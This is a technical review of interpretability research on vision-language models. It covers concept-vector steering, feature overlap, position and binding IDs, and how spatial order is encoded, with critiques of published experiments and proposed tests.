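Suppose the vector for redness is (1, 0) and the vector for brightness is (1, 1). A token with 4 units of redness and 3 of brightness is then h = (7, 3). Removing the redness should leave (3, 3), but removing the projection onto the probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves (5, 5). If later layers read redness from the first entry, only half of it is gone. The second entry has also changed from 3 to 5, although redness contributed nothing to it.

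The loss can be much larger if the probe's direction is far from the concept's own direction. Let c be the cosine between the two, and suppose that later layers respond only to the concept's own direction. The swap uses the probe's direction twice, first to measure how much of A is present and then to remove it. Each use multiplies the effect by c, so the swap removes only c² of the concept. It adds the same share of B if B's probe is equally inaccurate. That share is 81% when c = 0.9 and 9% when c = 0.3.

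Low cosines do occur, at least in text models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared probe directions with the difference between class means, which is close to what the centroid method computes. The cosines between them were only 0.25 to 0.46, and the probes steered weakly. According to the swap formula, a swap with cosines that low would move 6% to 21% of the concept. A prediction based on the cosines and each direction's side effects matched the shape of the measured steering curve in all six cases, though some directions between the probe and the mean difference steered better than predicted.

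*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows in a toy example that a stronger signal can make the mismatch worse. When the values along the concept's axis are multiplied by 1,000, a logistic-regression classifier's weight on that axis shrinks in proportion, because a small weight is now enough to separate the classes. The classifier's direction then points further away from the concept's axis, even though the concept is now the largest signal in the data.

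Probes sometimes find the concept's direction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), also on text models, classifier and mean-difference directions for "compassion" had cosines of 0.98 and 0.99. For "honesty" in a Qwen model the cosine fell to 0.80, which the paper attributes to greater overlap between the two classes of activations. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives an example in which the classifier's direction is nearly right but its vector is far too short. Neither overlap nor vector length can be the problem here, because Savietto and colleagues' probes separated the classes almost perfectly and they scaled every vector to length 1.

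The design of the probe may matter more. An attention probe can succeed by finding one distinctive patch, such as a corner of the square, and its direction may then represent the corner better than the whole object. Savietto and colleagues also trained a probe that averages all the tokens equally. On Qwen, this probe was less accurate on new images than the attention probe (88.3% compared with 99.9%), but 53.5% of its swaps succeeded, while none of the attention probe's did. Its success rate was only 2.9% on InternVL and 10.4% on Gemma, so equal averaging does not work well for every model.

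A failed swap also doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes text models in which a concept is present but steering has no effect, because the steering direction doesn't align with what the output layer uses. A similar mismatch could limit InternVL's centroid vectors for coloured shapes. Its PCA-regularised probes did better, at 46.8%, so the centroids missed some information the model could use.

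### What overlap does to the swap

Overlap also affects the swap itself. Write p for the token's original projection onto v(A). After the swap, the projection onto v(A) is

h′ · v(A) = p − p + p(v(A) · v(B)) = p(v(A) · v(B))

The first two terms cancel, but the new B component brings back some of A. If the overlap is 0.5 and p was 10, a projection of 5 onto A remains. Swapping red for orange should therefore remove less of red than swapping it for a colour whose vector is perpendicular to red's. Success rates for each pair of colours would show whether this happens, but the published averages combine all the pairs.

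The swap can also change an object that nobody meant to edit. For a third concept C, the formula gives

h′ · v(C) = h · v(C) + p(v(B) · v(C) − v(A) · v(C))

Replacing concept A's vector with concept B's also weakens a third concept, C, if C's vector overlaps more with A's than with B's. In a made-up example, suppose v(A) = (1, 0, 0), v(B) = (0, 1, 0) and v(C) = (0.6, 0, 0.8). A token at object C has the activation (6, 0, 8), which is 10 units along v(C). The token contains no object A, but its projection onto v(A) is 6 because v(A) and v(C) overlap. The swap moves those 6 units to v(B), which changes the activation to (0, 6, 8). The projection onto v(C) falls from 10 to 6.4, a loss of 36%.

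The scenes with coloured shapes contained likely victims of this effect. When the researchers swapped a red square for a blue triangle, there could also be a red circle in the scene. In the idealised model, where its token is the sum of perpendicular "red" and "circle" directions, the swap turns that token into

circle + ½ red + ½ blue + ½ triangle − ½ square

After the swap, the circle is as blue as it is red. Between 25% and 75% of the distractors shared a colour or shape with A, but the control object C never shared a feature with A or B, so it was the kind of object the swap was least likely to disturb. Asking whether the red circle was still there would have been a harder test of whether the swap changes only its target.

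Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derived a general bound on such side effects for a simplified linear model. When an intervention changes one feature by δ, the part of the bound that depends on the intervention is proportional to δ² times the average squared overlap between features. Halving every overlap cuts that part to a quarter, and doubling δ quadruples it.

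The researchers then reduced the overlap in a real text model, Gemma 2 2B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained it with a penalty on overlap between the features, inserted it halfway through the model and fine-tuned the model around it. In one maths problem, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the correct answer of 624. Across their tests on first names, the swaps changed less besides the name when the penalty was stronger.

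Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, stayed about the same as the penalty increased. Less overlap made the model easier to edit but didn't clearly improve its accuracy on problems where nothing was edited. This result is only weak evidence against the overlap explanation, since such problems rarely require a model to distinguish many similar objects.

### Steering several features together

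*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) claims to have found direct evidence of interference between features in a VLM. Zhou trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Qwen3-VL-8B and selected two sets of features linked to visual reasoning. Strengthening the first set raised accuracy on synthetic questions by 1.03 percentage points, but intervening on both sets together lowered it by 1.67 points and changed 14.73% of the answers. The sets' average directions had a cosine similarity of −0.33. Zhou concludes that the sets work against each other and calls the limit on combining them an "Interference Boundary".

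The comparison does not support that conclusion well. The intervention multiplies each selected feature by a scale s, which changes the activation by (s − 1) times the feature's contribution. Zhou used s = 2 for the single set and s = 0.5 for the combined set, which by this formula doubles the features in the first and halves those in the second. The model evidently depends on these features, since setting the single set to zero changed 57% of its answers. Halving the combined set could therefore lower accuracy without any interference. A fairer comparison would strengthen both sets by the same total amount.

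The controls suggest that the combined set had little special effect on the synthetic questions. When Zhou shuffled which features belonged to it, the intervention changed the same share of answers, 14.73%. Accuracy fell by 0.67 points with the shuffled set and by 1.67 with the real one, a difference of about six questions in 600. In InternVL3.5-8B, strengthening the first set alone lowered accuracy by 1.30 points. The combined intervention caused a larger drop, 6.29 points, on NLVR2, a set of statements about pairs of photographs. However, this test also compared strengthened features with weakened ones.

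The geometry is a further problem for Zhou's claim that the two sets nearly cancel and leave mostly noise. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of −0.33 only partly cancel: their sum is about 1.16 times as long as either one, compared with 1.41 times if they were perpendicular. The overlap explanation for multi-object errors also concerns positive cosines, such as the one between "red square" and "red circle", which the study did not vary. Zhou proposes removing the component that the two sets share before adding them, which would be a more relevant experiment, but gives no results for it.

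### From steerable vectors to explained errors

The projection swap changes the colour information at the point where the image enters the language model, much as repainting the rose would change it in the image. The model then calls the rose blue, which shows that later layers use the colour information in those vectors. They would do so whether the model's usual mistakes came from overlap or from some other fault. Savietto and colleagues also ran the swaps only on images that the models had answered correctly. The swaps therefore support the second of the four claims set out earlier, that changing the information changes the answer, but they don't test the fourth.

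Their own results give some reason for doubt. Centroid vectors for coloured shapes steered InternVL less than half as often as Qwen, yet overlap between those vectors correlated with search errors about equally strongly in both models. If the correlation arose because the models compute with these vectors, it should probably be weaker in InternVL, where the vectors have less control over the answer. If overlap mainly reflects how similar the objects look, the correlation could be equally strong in both.

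A closely related correlation appears in a text model. *Adversarial Concept Search* gave Llama-3.2-3B two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and kept only those where the model could answer each step separately. The closer the vectors for the two steps were, the less often the model combined them correctly. The correlation was −0.855 over groups of questions, so averaging inflates it, as it does in the search results. The researchers did not change the vectors to see whether the errors disappeared.

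The paper also explains why overlap between vectors need not cause errors. If only a few features are active at once and there is no noise, a suitable decoder can recover them exactly despite the overlap. To test whether overlap causes the model's errors, an experiment therefore has to change the overlap and observe the errors.

One version would start from failed searches. Suppose an image contains purple stars and blue hearts but no purple heart, and the model wrongly reports one. A researcher could weaken the part of each distractor's tokens that lies along the target's vector v(T):

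h′ = h − β(h · v(T)) v(T), with β between 0 and 1

If the model now answers "no", this is only weak evidence, because the edit removes signs of a purple heart and would push almost any model towards "no". Missed targets are a better test. When the model has overlooked a purple heart, the same edit to the distractors should change its answer from "no" to "yes", because the distractors no longer draw attention away from the target.

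A harder problem is that this edit can, in effect, remove some of the distractors' colour. In the idealised model, a purple star's token is purple + star. With β = 0.5 it becomes 0.75 purple + star − 0.25 heart, so the star has lost a quarter of its purple. Models are already known to do better when distractors share fewer features with the target, and a successful repair might show only that. The researcher should therefore also ask the model whether the image contains a purple star. If the model can no longer find one, the edit has removed a feature instead of preventing a confusion.

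A matched control would change the same tokens by the same amount, but along a feature that the target lacks, in this case "star". Running the edit on correctly answered images would show how many right answers it makes wrong. The researcher could also increase the overlap on those images, which should make the model falsely report the combination whose vector is now closer to the distractors' vectors.

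Nobody appears to have published a test of the overlap explanation that replaces a concept vector. Haputhanthri and colleagues came close when they measured attention to distractors that shared a feature with the target and trained a model to point, but they never edited the shared component. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested a different cause of VLM errors, conflict between the image and what the language model predicts. It tried to repair these errors by steering. Steering in an early layer gained 3.4% with a single direction and 3.8% with sparse-autoencoder features, but most of the errors remained.

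Researchers could avoid the repainting problem by training a VLM with a penalty like the one Miller and colleagues used, so that its later layers learn to use the less overlapping vectors. They could then count illusory conjunctions before and after training, and compare the change with the change after equally long training without the penalty. They would also have to test new combinations of colour and shape, because the theory predicts that a model with less overlap will generalise less well.

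Assouel, Campbell and colleagues tested a rival explanation with a repair experiment in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025). They studied scenes in which objects share many features and binding errors are common. When they replaced the models' internal codes for the objects' positions with more robust codes from scenes with more varied features, performance recovered. Shared features may therefore cause many of these errors by degrading the codes that keep objects apart, in which case overlap between concept vectors would be at most an indirect cause.

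## Position codes that tie features to objects

Assouel and colleagues use the term "position IDs" for the codes they replaced. A position ID identifies an object by its place and contains no information about its colour or shape. A model that has one for each object can keep track of which features belong together without a separate representation for every combination. To find the colour of the circle, it can look up where the circle is and then read the colour at that place. A red square elsewhere does not interfere, because its colour is tied to a different place.

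### Naming the missing object

In their main task, the model sees an image with, say, a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, along with the start of a sentence: "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a". The correct continuation is "green triangle". Assouel and colleagues propose that the model finds it in three stages, each of which relies on a different set of attention heads:

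1. At the words "red square", ID retrieval heads match the description to the patches of the red square and copy that object's position ID to the words. They do the same for the blue circle.
2. At the last token, ID selection heads use the IDs of the named objects to produce the ID of the one that remains.
3. Also at the last token, feature retrieval heads use that ID to find the triangle's patches and bring back "green" and "triangle".

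The 2025 version of *Visual symbolic mechanisms* described only two types of head, one that computed the target's ID and one that retrieved its features.

The researchers first looked for this sequence in the vectors of Qwen2-VL. They measured how similar the vectors from different trials were, and compared the result with two idealised patterns. In one, trials are similar if the objects in question are close together in the image, and in the other, if the objects share a colour or shape. Just after the description of a named object, the match with the position pattern was strongest in layers 14 to 17. At the last token, the match was strongest in layers 18 to 21 for the missing object's position and in layers 23 to 26 for its features. The model therefore seems to represent the missing object's position before its features.

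### How patching separates the stages

These are only correlations, so Assouel and colleagues also patched the output of one attention head at a time. Suppose an image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the prompt mentions only the red square. The model should continue with "blue". Each patching condition copies a head's output from a second run that differs in one respect:

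- **ID retrieval.** The two objects have swapped places in the second image, and the researchers copy the output at the words "red square". Those words should now carry the ID for "right". The selection heads should then choose "left", where the original image has the red square, so the model should repeat "red".
- **ID selection.** The images are the same as for ID retrieval, but the researchers copy the output at the last token. In the second image the missing circle is on the left, so the copied ID means "left" and the model should again repeat "red".
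- **Feature retrieval.** The objects keep their places, but the second image has, for example, a green triangle instead of the blue circle. The researchers copy the output at the last token, and the model should answer "green".

The design separates selection from feature retrieval even though both happen at the last token. When the objects swap places, the missing object is still a blue circle, so a head that carries only its features has the same output in both runs, and copying that output has no effect. Copying also has no effect for a head that carries only the missing object's position when that object changes but stays in place.

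Each head's score is its indirect effect on a logit difference, here the expected answer's logit minus the original answer's.

In Qwen2-VL, the ID retrieval heads are mainly in layers 12 to 16, the ID selection heads in layers 18 and 19, and the feature retrieval heads in layers 20 to 27. These ranges roughly agree with the similarity analysis. The evidence is weakest for individual ID retrieval heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, patching the strongest one changed the logit difference by only about 0.2, compared with about 2 for the strongest feature retrieval head. ID retrieval may be spread across many heads, in which case patching one of them would have little effect.

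### Giving one object another's ID

To change only the position ID, Assouel and colleagues averaged each head's output over many images for each position and used the difference to edit new runs:

o′ = o + α(d(new position) − d(old position))

They tested this on 200 photorealistic renderings of two animals, such as a red dolphin and a white camel on a beach. The prompt named one animal, and swapping the IDs should make the model name that animal's colour again. For the feature retrieval heads, they edited the queries instead of the outputs. An attention head compares its query vector with a key from each token to determine which tokens it reads from, so the query should contain the ID to be matched. For all three types of head, the swap produced the predicted answer more than 79% of the time in each of the seven models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters.

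Those results use the strength and number of heads that worked best in each case, and the paper doesn't mention using separate images to choose them. The strengths tried for retrieval heads went up to about 100 times the natural difference, so some of these edits may have pushed activations far outside their normal range. The paper also has no random-direction control. However, the images contained only three colours, so a model naming one at random would give the predicted colour a third of the time, far below 79%.

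In the next experiment, the researchers fixed α at 2 instead of tuning it. They asked each model for the colour of a named shape and swapped the average IDs in the keys of the two objects' patches. They left the values, the vectors that a head copies from the patches it reads, unchanged. All six models they tested tended to give the colour of the other object. This suggests that the feature retrieval heads find an object by the ID in its keys and then read whatever features are there.

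The edit came before the model applied its rotary position embedding (RoPE), a standard way to mark a token's place by rotating its queries and keys, so the ID is not just that rotation. Researchers disagree about where the ID comes from. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, concludes that the language model reconstructs positions instead of relying on those in the encoder's output.

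Assouel and colleagues also took average IDs from the missing-object task and added them to each model's 100 strongest selection heads while it answered a different kind of question, such as which colour is directly above the circle. Accuracy rose in five models, and the other two were already near their maximum. The IDs evidently have a similar meaning in both tasks. The improvement is weaker evidence about the original errors, because the experimenters presumably had to know the correct object to add its ID.

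Nobody knows in advance which ID the model gives to each object in a real photograph. The researchers therefore had five models list the objects in images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and assumed that the order of the list followed the order of the IDs. They averaged the selection heads' output for the first object over one set of photographs. In a second set, they inserted this average when the model was about to name the second object, which should make it repeat the first. They report that this worked too. The first object's location varies between photographs, so the average may encode the start of a list as much as a particular location.

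### Places relative to other objects

A position ID could mark a fixed place in the image or a place relative to the other objects. To test which, Assouel and colleagues arranged four objects in a two-by-two block and put the block in each corner of a three-by-three grid. The central cell belongs to all four blocks but has a different position in each. For example, it is the lower-right cell of the upper-left block. In the Qwen models, the vector at the last token followed the object's position within the block. This pattern was weaker in the LLaVA models, which the researchers suggest may be due to different position embeddings or much less training data.

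They then tested the same question by patching. In one image, the object missing from the prompt was in the central cell, at the lower right of its block. They copied its ID into a run on a second image, where the block was elsewhere and the prompt left out two objects, one in the central cell and one at the lower right of the block. The results agreed with the similarity analysis. A Qwen model tended to name the object at the lower right of the block.

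A relative code depends on several objects at once, since a patch's own coordinates can't determine whether its object is at the left or right of a group. Position IDs are therefore less likely to be simply a copy of the position embeddings. They also differ from a code for exact location, which would be the same whatever else was in the image. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes location vectors at object words, called spatial IDs, and derives them directly from positional encodings.

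### Binding IDs in text models

Language models without vision face a similar problem when a text describes several people or things. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short passages that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city Bob lives in. They propose that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to each name and country:

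h(Alice) = f(Alice) + b(name, 0)    h(France) = f(France) + b(country, 0)

h(Bob) = f(Bob) + b(name, 1)    h(Thailand) = f(Thailand) + b(country, 1)

To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag has the same number as Bob's. The tags don't depend on which names or countries are in the passage.

If this explanation is right, swapping the tags of the two names should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the tags of the two countries should have the same effect, and swapping both pairs should restore the original answers. Feng and Steinhardt made these swaps in LLaMA-30B using the difference between the tags, which they estimated by averaging over 500 samples.

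In 2025, Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi ran the same kind of test on a VLM, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*. An image showed two objects, such as a green sphere and a red cube, and the text said that the green object contained item P and the red object contained item I. The model then had to say which item the sphere contained, which requires linking the sphere's patches to the words "green object" and then to the letter. The researchers estimated the tag differences from shapes, colours and letters that did not occur in the test.

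| Tags exchanged | LLaMA-30B, names and countries | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, objects and items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Names or objects | 0 / 1 | 0 / 5 |
| Countries or items | 0 / 3 | 5 / 0 |
| Both | 97 / 99 | 100 / 95 |
| Names or objects, random vectors | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

*Answers that match the original passage, in per cent, for questions about the first and second name or object. From Feng and Steinhardt and Saravanan and colleagues.*

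The double exchange is a stronger control than the random vectors. If the edits worked by damaging the activations, two edits should do more damage than one, but with both, the original answers returned almost completely.

Saravanan and colleagues conclude that VLMs use binding IDs to link images and text. But the objects in their experiments were always in fixed places, so the vector that distinguishes the first object from the second could also encode its location. Changing the objects' rotary positions did not alter the answers, but that change would not remove location information already in the residual stream. The result is therefore compatible with IDs that encode order and with IDs that encode location. Telling them apart would require varying the objects' places independently of the order in which the text mentions them.

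Binding IDs in text are at least partly general. When Feng and Steinhardt transferred them from a task about coloured shapes to passages with three names and countries, the model answered 71% of questions correctly, compared with 31% for random vectors and 33% for chance. The intended exchanges also worked better in larger models. But the same researchers found a question-answering task in which the model binds differently. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that, in models trained on both text and images, the binding strategy depends on the image encoder and can differ between training runs that start from different random values. The three stages may therefore not describe every VLM.

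### A stricter test in a newer model

The clearest independent support comes from *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3-VL-8B. The model saw strips of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and answered questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The researchers chose pairs of images and questions so that each kind of information a patch might carry would lead to a different letter. For example, copying the finished answer would give the letter from the second run, while copying a pointer to the third panel would give the letter in the third panel of the original image.

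Copying the outputs of 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 at the word "star" moved the pointer in 85.9% of cases. Copying the outputs of 16 random heads from the same layers moved it in at most 0.1%. The researchers chose the heads using one set of image pairs and measured their effect on 500 other pairs, so these figures don't have the selection problem of the animal experiment.

The researchers then tested the parts of the matching step separately. The queries at "star" should contain the requested shape, and the keys of the image patches should indicate which shape is where. When the researchers copied only the queries of eight heads from a run that asked about a heart, the model gave the letter in the original image's heart in 81.0% of cases. When they replaced only the keys for another set of eight heads, the model answered as if the star were where it was in the second image in 83.1% of cases.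 Replacing the values that the binding heads read had almost no effect. These heads therefore retrieve a location, as the position-ID account requires, and the letter comes later from the image itself.

A second group, the relay heads, carries the pointer from the word "star" to the token where the answer begins. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked these heads from reading the text, the model kept its original answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked random heads. The model needs this step because the question names the target object, whereas in the missing-object task it has to infer the target from the objects already named.

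The newer study also suggests how a model chooses among several remaining objects. If the question asks for the letter in every heart, the model uses something like a cursor to track how far it has got in the list, then continues with the nearest matching panel after that point. None of this explains errors by itself, but Gandikota and colleagues suggest it may help explain why long descriptions repeat or skip objects.

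### What happens when objects share features

Assouel and colleagues returned to the missing-object task to connect position IDs to errors, using grids of four or nine objects. In some scenes, every object had its own colour and shape. In others, the objects shared features, covering every combination of two colours and two shapes or of three colours and three shapes. The models made more mistakes when objects shared features, and their vectors matched the objects' positions less closely, both at the words for the named objects and at the last token. Assouel and colleagues interpret this as less accurate retrieval of IDs followed by more ambiguous selection.

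The decline at the last token is hard to interpret alone. If the model has selected the wrong object, the token's vector may accurately encode that object's position and still not match the correct object's position. The decline at the earlier words is better evidence because the model has not yet had to select an object at that point.

These scenes already contain every combination of their colours and shapes, so the errors are also not illusory conjunctions in the usual sense. A wrong answer must either repeat an object that the prompt has already named or include a colour or shape that isn't in the image. Faulty selection should produce repeats. These scenes should be easier in one respect, because after "a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a", a model could infer "blue circle" from the pattern of words without looking at the image.

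In the paper's appendix, the researchers test whether faulty IDs cause these errors. They averaged the selection heads' output for each place in the grid across correctly answered trials with varied features, then put these averages into the same heads during trials with shared features.

| Model | Varied features | Shared features | Shared features, IDs replaced | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
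| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3 | 27.5 | 32.1 | 11 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 29 |

*Accuracy on the missing-object task in per cent, from Assouel and colleagues. The last column, also in per cent, is calculated from their figures.*

Accuracy improved in all four models, but the replacement closed at most half of the gap. This is still the closest thing to a repair experiment for binding errors in these models, and it shows that the later stages can often find the right features when they receive a clear ID. The researchers draw the stronger conclusion that ID failures cause binding errors.

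That conclusion needs more support, mainly because the replacement seems to contain the answer. The paper does not specify which average it used in each trial, but the natural choice is the one for the missing object's place. That patch would indicate which object to name, so it would help if the original IDs were blurred, but also if the model had failed to retain which objects the prompt mentioned or had given too much probability to a wrong continuation. The paper reports no patch with random vectors or with the ID of a wrong place. It also reports only overall accuracy, not how many correct answers the replacement made wrong.

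A better comparison would use trials the model got wrong even though the objects' features varied. If the replacement corrected just as many of those, it would be helping the model name the missing object in general, not fixing a problem specific to shared features. Researchers could also sharpen the IDs at the words for the named objects and leave the last token unchanged. The model would then still have to work out the target itself, so any improvement could not come from being given the answer.

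Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered 38% of the trials incorrectly when given position IDs from successful runs. Perhaps other heads kept supplying the old ID, or the feature retrieval heads also made mistakes. If feature retrieval also gets worse when objects share features, faulty position IDs can't explain all the errors.

### How overlap could blur a position ID

The overlap explanation and the position-ID account could both be true. A model has to find the red square by comparing features before it can retrieve the square's position. Overlap between "red square" and "red circle" could disturb this comparison even if the position codes work well.

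Suppose a red square is at (−1, 1), a red circle at (1, 1), a blue square at (−1, −1) and a blue circle at (1, −1). Under the simple attention rule from the earlier search example, a search for the red square gives it 53% of the attention, the red circle and the blue square 20% each, and the blue circle 7%. If the head returns the average position, weighted by attention, the result is (−0.46, 0.46). If the other three objects shared no features with the red square, it would get 71% of the attention and the result would be (−0.61, 0.61). Shared features therefore move the retrieved position towards the middle of the grid, which makes it harder to tell which object the words refer to.

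Feng and Steinhardt removed the binding IDs from two name–country pairs in LLaMA-13B, a text model, and added new ones at varying distances from each other. The model answered reliably when the two IDs were far apart, but its accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance, when they were close together. If position IDs behave the same way, overlapping features would cause errors by bringing the IDs of different objects too close together. This combined explanation would predict the attention pattern that Haputhanthri and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-VL, where most attention went to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

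The two accounts predict different mistakes. If a pointer lands fully on the wrong object, the model should report a real object with all its own features. Direct interference between concept vectors should more often produce combinations that aren't in the image, although a pointer that falls between two objects might do the same. If blurred positions cause the errors, models should also confuse neighbouring objects more often than distant ones with the same features. If only the overlap of features matters, rearranging the objects should make little difference. Because the Qwen models encode relative places, a test of this would have to change which objects are neighbours, not only the gaps between them.

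Position IDs also don't account for everything the overlap explanation covers. In the experiments on position IDs, the prompt referred to objects that were present. When a model has to decide whether there is a purple heart among purple stars and blue hearts, there may be no purple heart and so no correct position to retrieve. Attention weights always add up to 1, so a retrieval head still reads from somewhere, most likely from objects with only the right color or only the right shape. To answer "no", the model needs a further check that the object there is a purple heart, and nobody has yet located such a check among the three types of head.

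Researchers could test the combined explanation by weakening the features that distractors share with the target, as in the experiment proposed for overlap, and measuring whether the position ID at the object's name becomes more accurate. They could then restore the old, blurred ID while keeping the shared features weak. If any improvement in the model's answers disappeared, overlap would be causing errors through the position IDs. If the improvement remained, overlap would have a separate effect on the answers.

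## Where the layout of the scene is encoded

The information in position IDs could come from the vision encoder, which attaches a position code to every patch, or from the fixed order in which the language model receives the visual tokens. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues tested five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters to find the source of the ordering signal, which marks objects as first, second or third. If this signal comes from the encoder but is weak, a model could confuse left and right even when its later steps work.

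Their simplest images show three coloured squares in a row or column. The model completes a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". To check that Qwen2-VL-7B uses order here, the researchers took the last token's vector from a second run, with other colours and another direction in the question, and copied it into the original run. Copying it in layers 0 to 19 had no effect. In layers 20 to 22, the model gave the colour of the square in the original image that was at the second run's target position. From layer 23, it gave the second run's colour. The last token therefore holds a position before it holds a colour, as in the missing-object task. All five models showed the same sequence.

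### Strips in the background

Cui and colleagues next trained linear probes to classify the squares' visual tokens, as they leave the projector, as first, second or third. The probes were almost perfect on new images. On the rest of the image, they also labeled the blank tokens above and below the left square "first". The predictions formed vertical strips for squares in a row, horizontal strips for squares in a column, and diagonal strips for squares on a diagonal. The strips also appeared when the squares were on real backgrounds.

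A blank patch above the left square is also on the left, so a strip might reflect only each token's own coordinates. To separate coordinates from order, the researchers used two layouts, one shifted left and one shifted right, so that the last square of one occupied the same place as the first square of the other. A probe that uses only coordinates must give this shared place the same label in both layouts, so it can classify at most five of the six squares correctly, or 83%. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe trained on both layouts scored 81% at the start of the encoder and 99% by layer 10. Attention inside the encoder evidently adds information about the squares' order relative to each other.

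The vectors also contain the coordinates. A probe trained on one layout and tested on the other never scored above 10% in Gemma or 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B, but it would have transferred perfectly if the vectors encoded only the squares' order. These tests covered only the squares' own tokens, so they don't show whether the background tokens hold anything beyond their coordinates.

The timing of the strips suggests that they are a by-product of how each encoder marks position. Gemma's encoder adds a learned position vector to every patch at the input, and its strips are present before any attention. Qwen2-VL's encoder marks position only by rotating queries and keys inside attention, and its strips form over the first five to ten layers.

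### Swapping squares and swapping strips

To test whether the language model uses this information, Cui and colleagues copied vectors from one image into another. Suppose the original image has a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and a second image has them the other way round. The researchers put the vectors of the second image's red square into the left-hand place in the original, and those of its blue square into the right-hand place. Each place keeps its colour, but its vectors now come from the other side. If the model relies on what those vectors encode about order, it should name blue when asked for the left square.

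In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer at any layer, but swapping the squares together with their strips did, from the visual embeddings up to about layer 24. Cui and colleagues conclude that the encoder spreads the ordering signal across the image.

However, the two patches differ in size. In the Qwen models, a square covers 4 of the 144 visual tokens and a strip covers 48, so swapping two strips replaces two thirds of the image. In Gemma, the two strips cover only 96 of 256 tokens, and swapping them also changed the answers for squares in a row, so size alone probably does not explain the effect. A more direct test would swap the background without the squares. If that changed the answer, the background tokens alone could determine the order.

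The encoder is not always the source of the order. In Gemma, swapping strips in the encoder's output had no effect when the squares stood in a column. In Pixtral-12B, the swap worked only in layers 8 to 17 of the language model, which apparently builds the order itself. Pixtral was also by far the weakest of the five models, scoring 55% to 63% on the synthetic images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the order does come from the encoder, although swapping the visual embeddings had no effect. Swapping from layer 1 onwards worked, probably because this model also feeds features from inside the encoder into the first layers of the language model.

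### Removing the signal

In the ablation, Cui and colleagues replaced each square's visual embeddings with those of a square of the same colour that stood alone in the middle of another image. They replaced the background's embeddings with those of an empty image. The colours stayed in their places, but the new embeddings all came from images with at most one object, so they could not encode the squares' order.

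| Model | Squares | Shapes | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100 → 60 | 100 → 62 | 100 → 43 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100 → 62 | 100 → 51 | 96 → 19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98 → 57 | 99 → 64 | 99 → 54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 55 → 41 | 55 → 78 | 63 → 42 |

*Accuracy in per cent before and after the ablation, from Cui and colleagues.*

The researchers compare these scores with a chance level of 33% and infer that the language model makes up for part of the loss. But the question always names the middle square as its reference, so a model that avoids the named colour and picks one of the outer squares at random would get 50%. Most of the scores are only slightly above 50%, and four are below it, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that the language model makes up for any of the loss.

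Patching gives better evidence. After the ablation, swapping only the squares' tokens did change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer, but only in layers 11 to 20. At the input, the vectors of all the squares come from the middle of an image, so swapping them moves no information about order. Since swapping them several layers later changes the answer, the language model must have added that information in between. After layer 20 the swap probably comes too late, because the information about order has already reached the last token. In the intact model, the encoder's signal in the surrounding tokens would normally outweigh the information added by the language model and hide its effect.

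The second record also has a different form. Cui and colleagues repeated the swap with rows shifted to one side, so that coordinates and relative order predicted different answers. Swapping the encoder's output made both answers likely. Swapping the language model's record produced almost exclusively the answer predicted by relative order, which is consistent with the relative position IDs in the Qwen models.

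The ablation does not cleanly measure how much each source contributes. Tokens from an empty image still carry their own coordinates, so the language model could infer that a square is on the left from the blank tokens beside it. The squares' new tokens also carry the coordinates of the middle, which are wrong for the two outer squares. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from this conflict rather than from a missing signal. This might be why Qwen2-VL-2B scored only 19% on everyday objects, well below either chance level.

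### Strengthening the signal on failed photographs

If a weak ordering signal causes errors, strengthening it should repair them. Cui and colleagues tested this on COCO-spatial, a set of everyday photographs with questions such as "Is the dog to the left or to the right of the newspaper?" They added the probe directions to every visual token. The share of errors this repaired depended heavily on how they chose the steering strength.

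| How they chose the strength | Qwen2-VL-2B, ordering | Qwen2-VL-2B, random | Gemma-3-4B, ordering | Gemma-3-4B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each photograph | 54.5 | 13.1 | 40.2 | 9.6 |
| One per axis, same failures | 42.6 | 13.1 | 26.8 | 7.7 |
| One per axis, held-out failures | 34.6 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 11.3 |

*Failures repaired in per cent, from Cui and colleagues. The last row combines their results for the two axes, with 52 held-out failures for Qwen and 62 for Gemma.*

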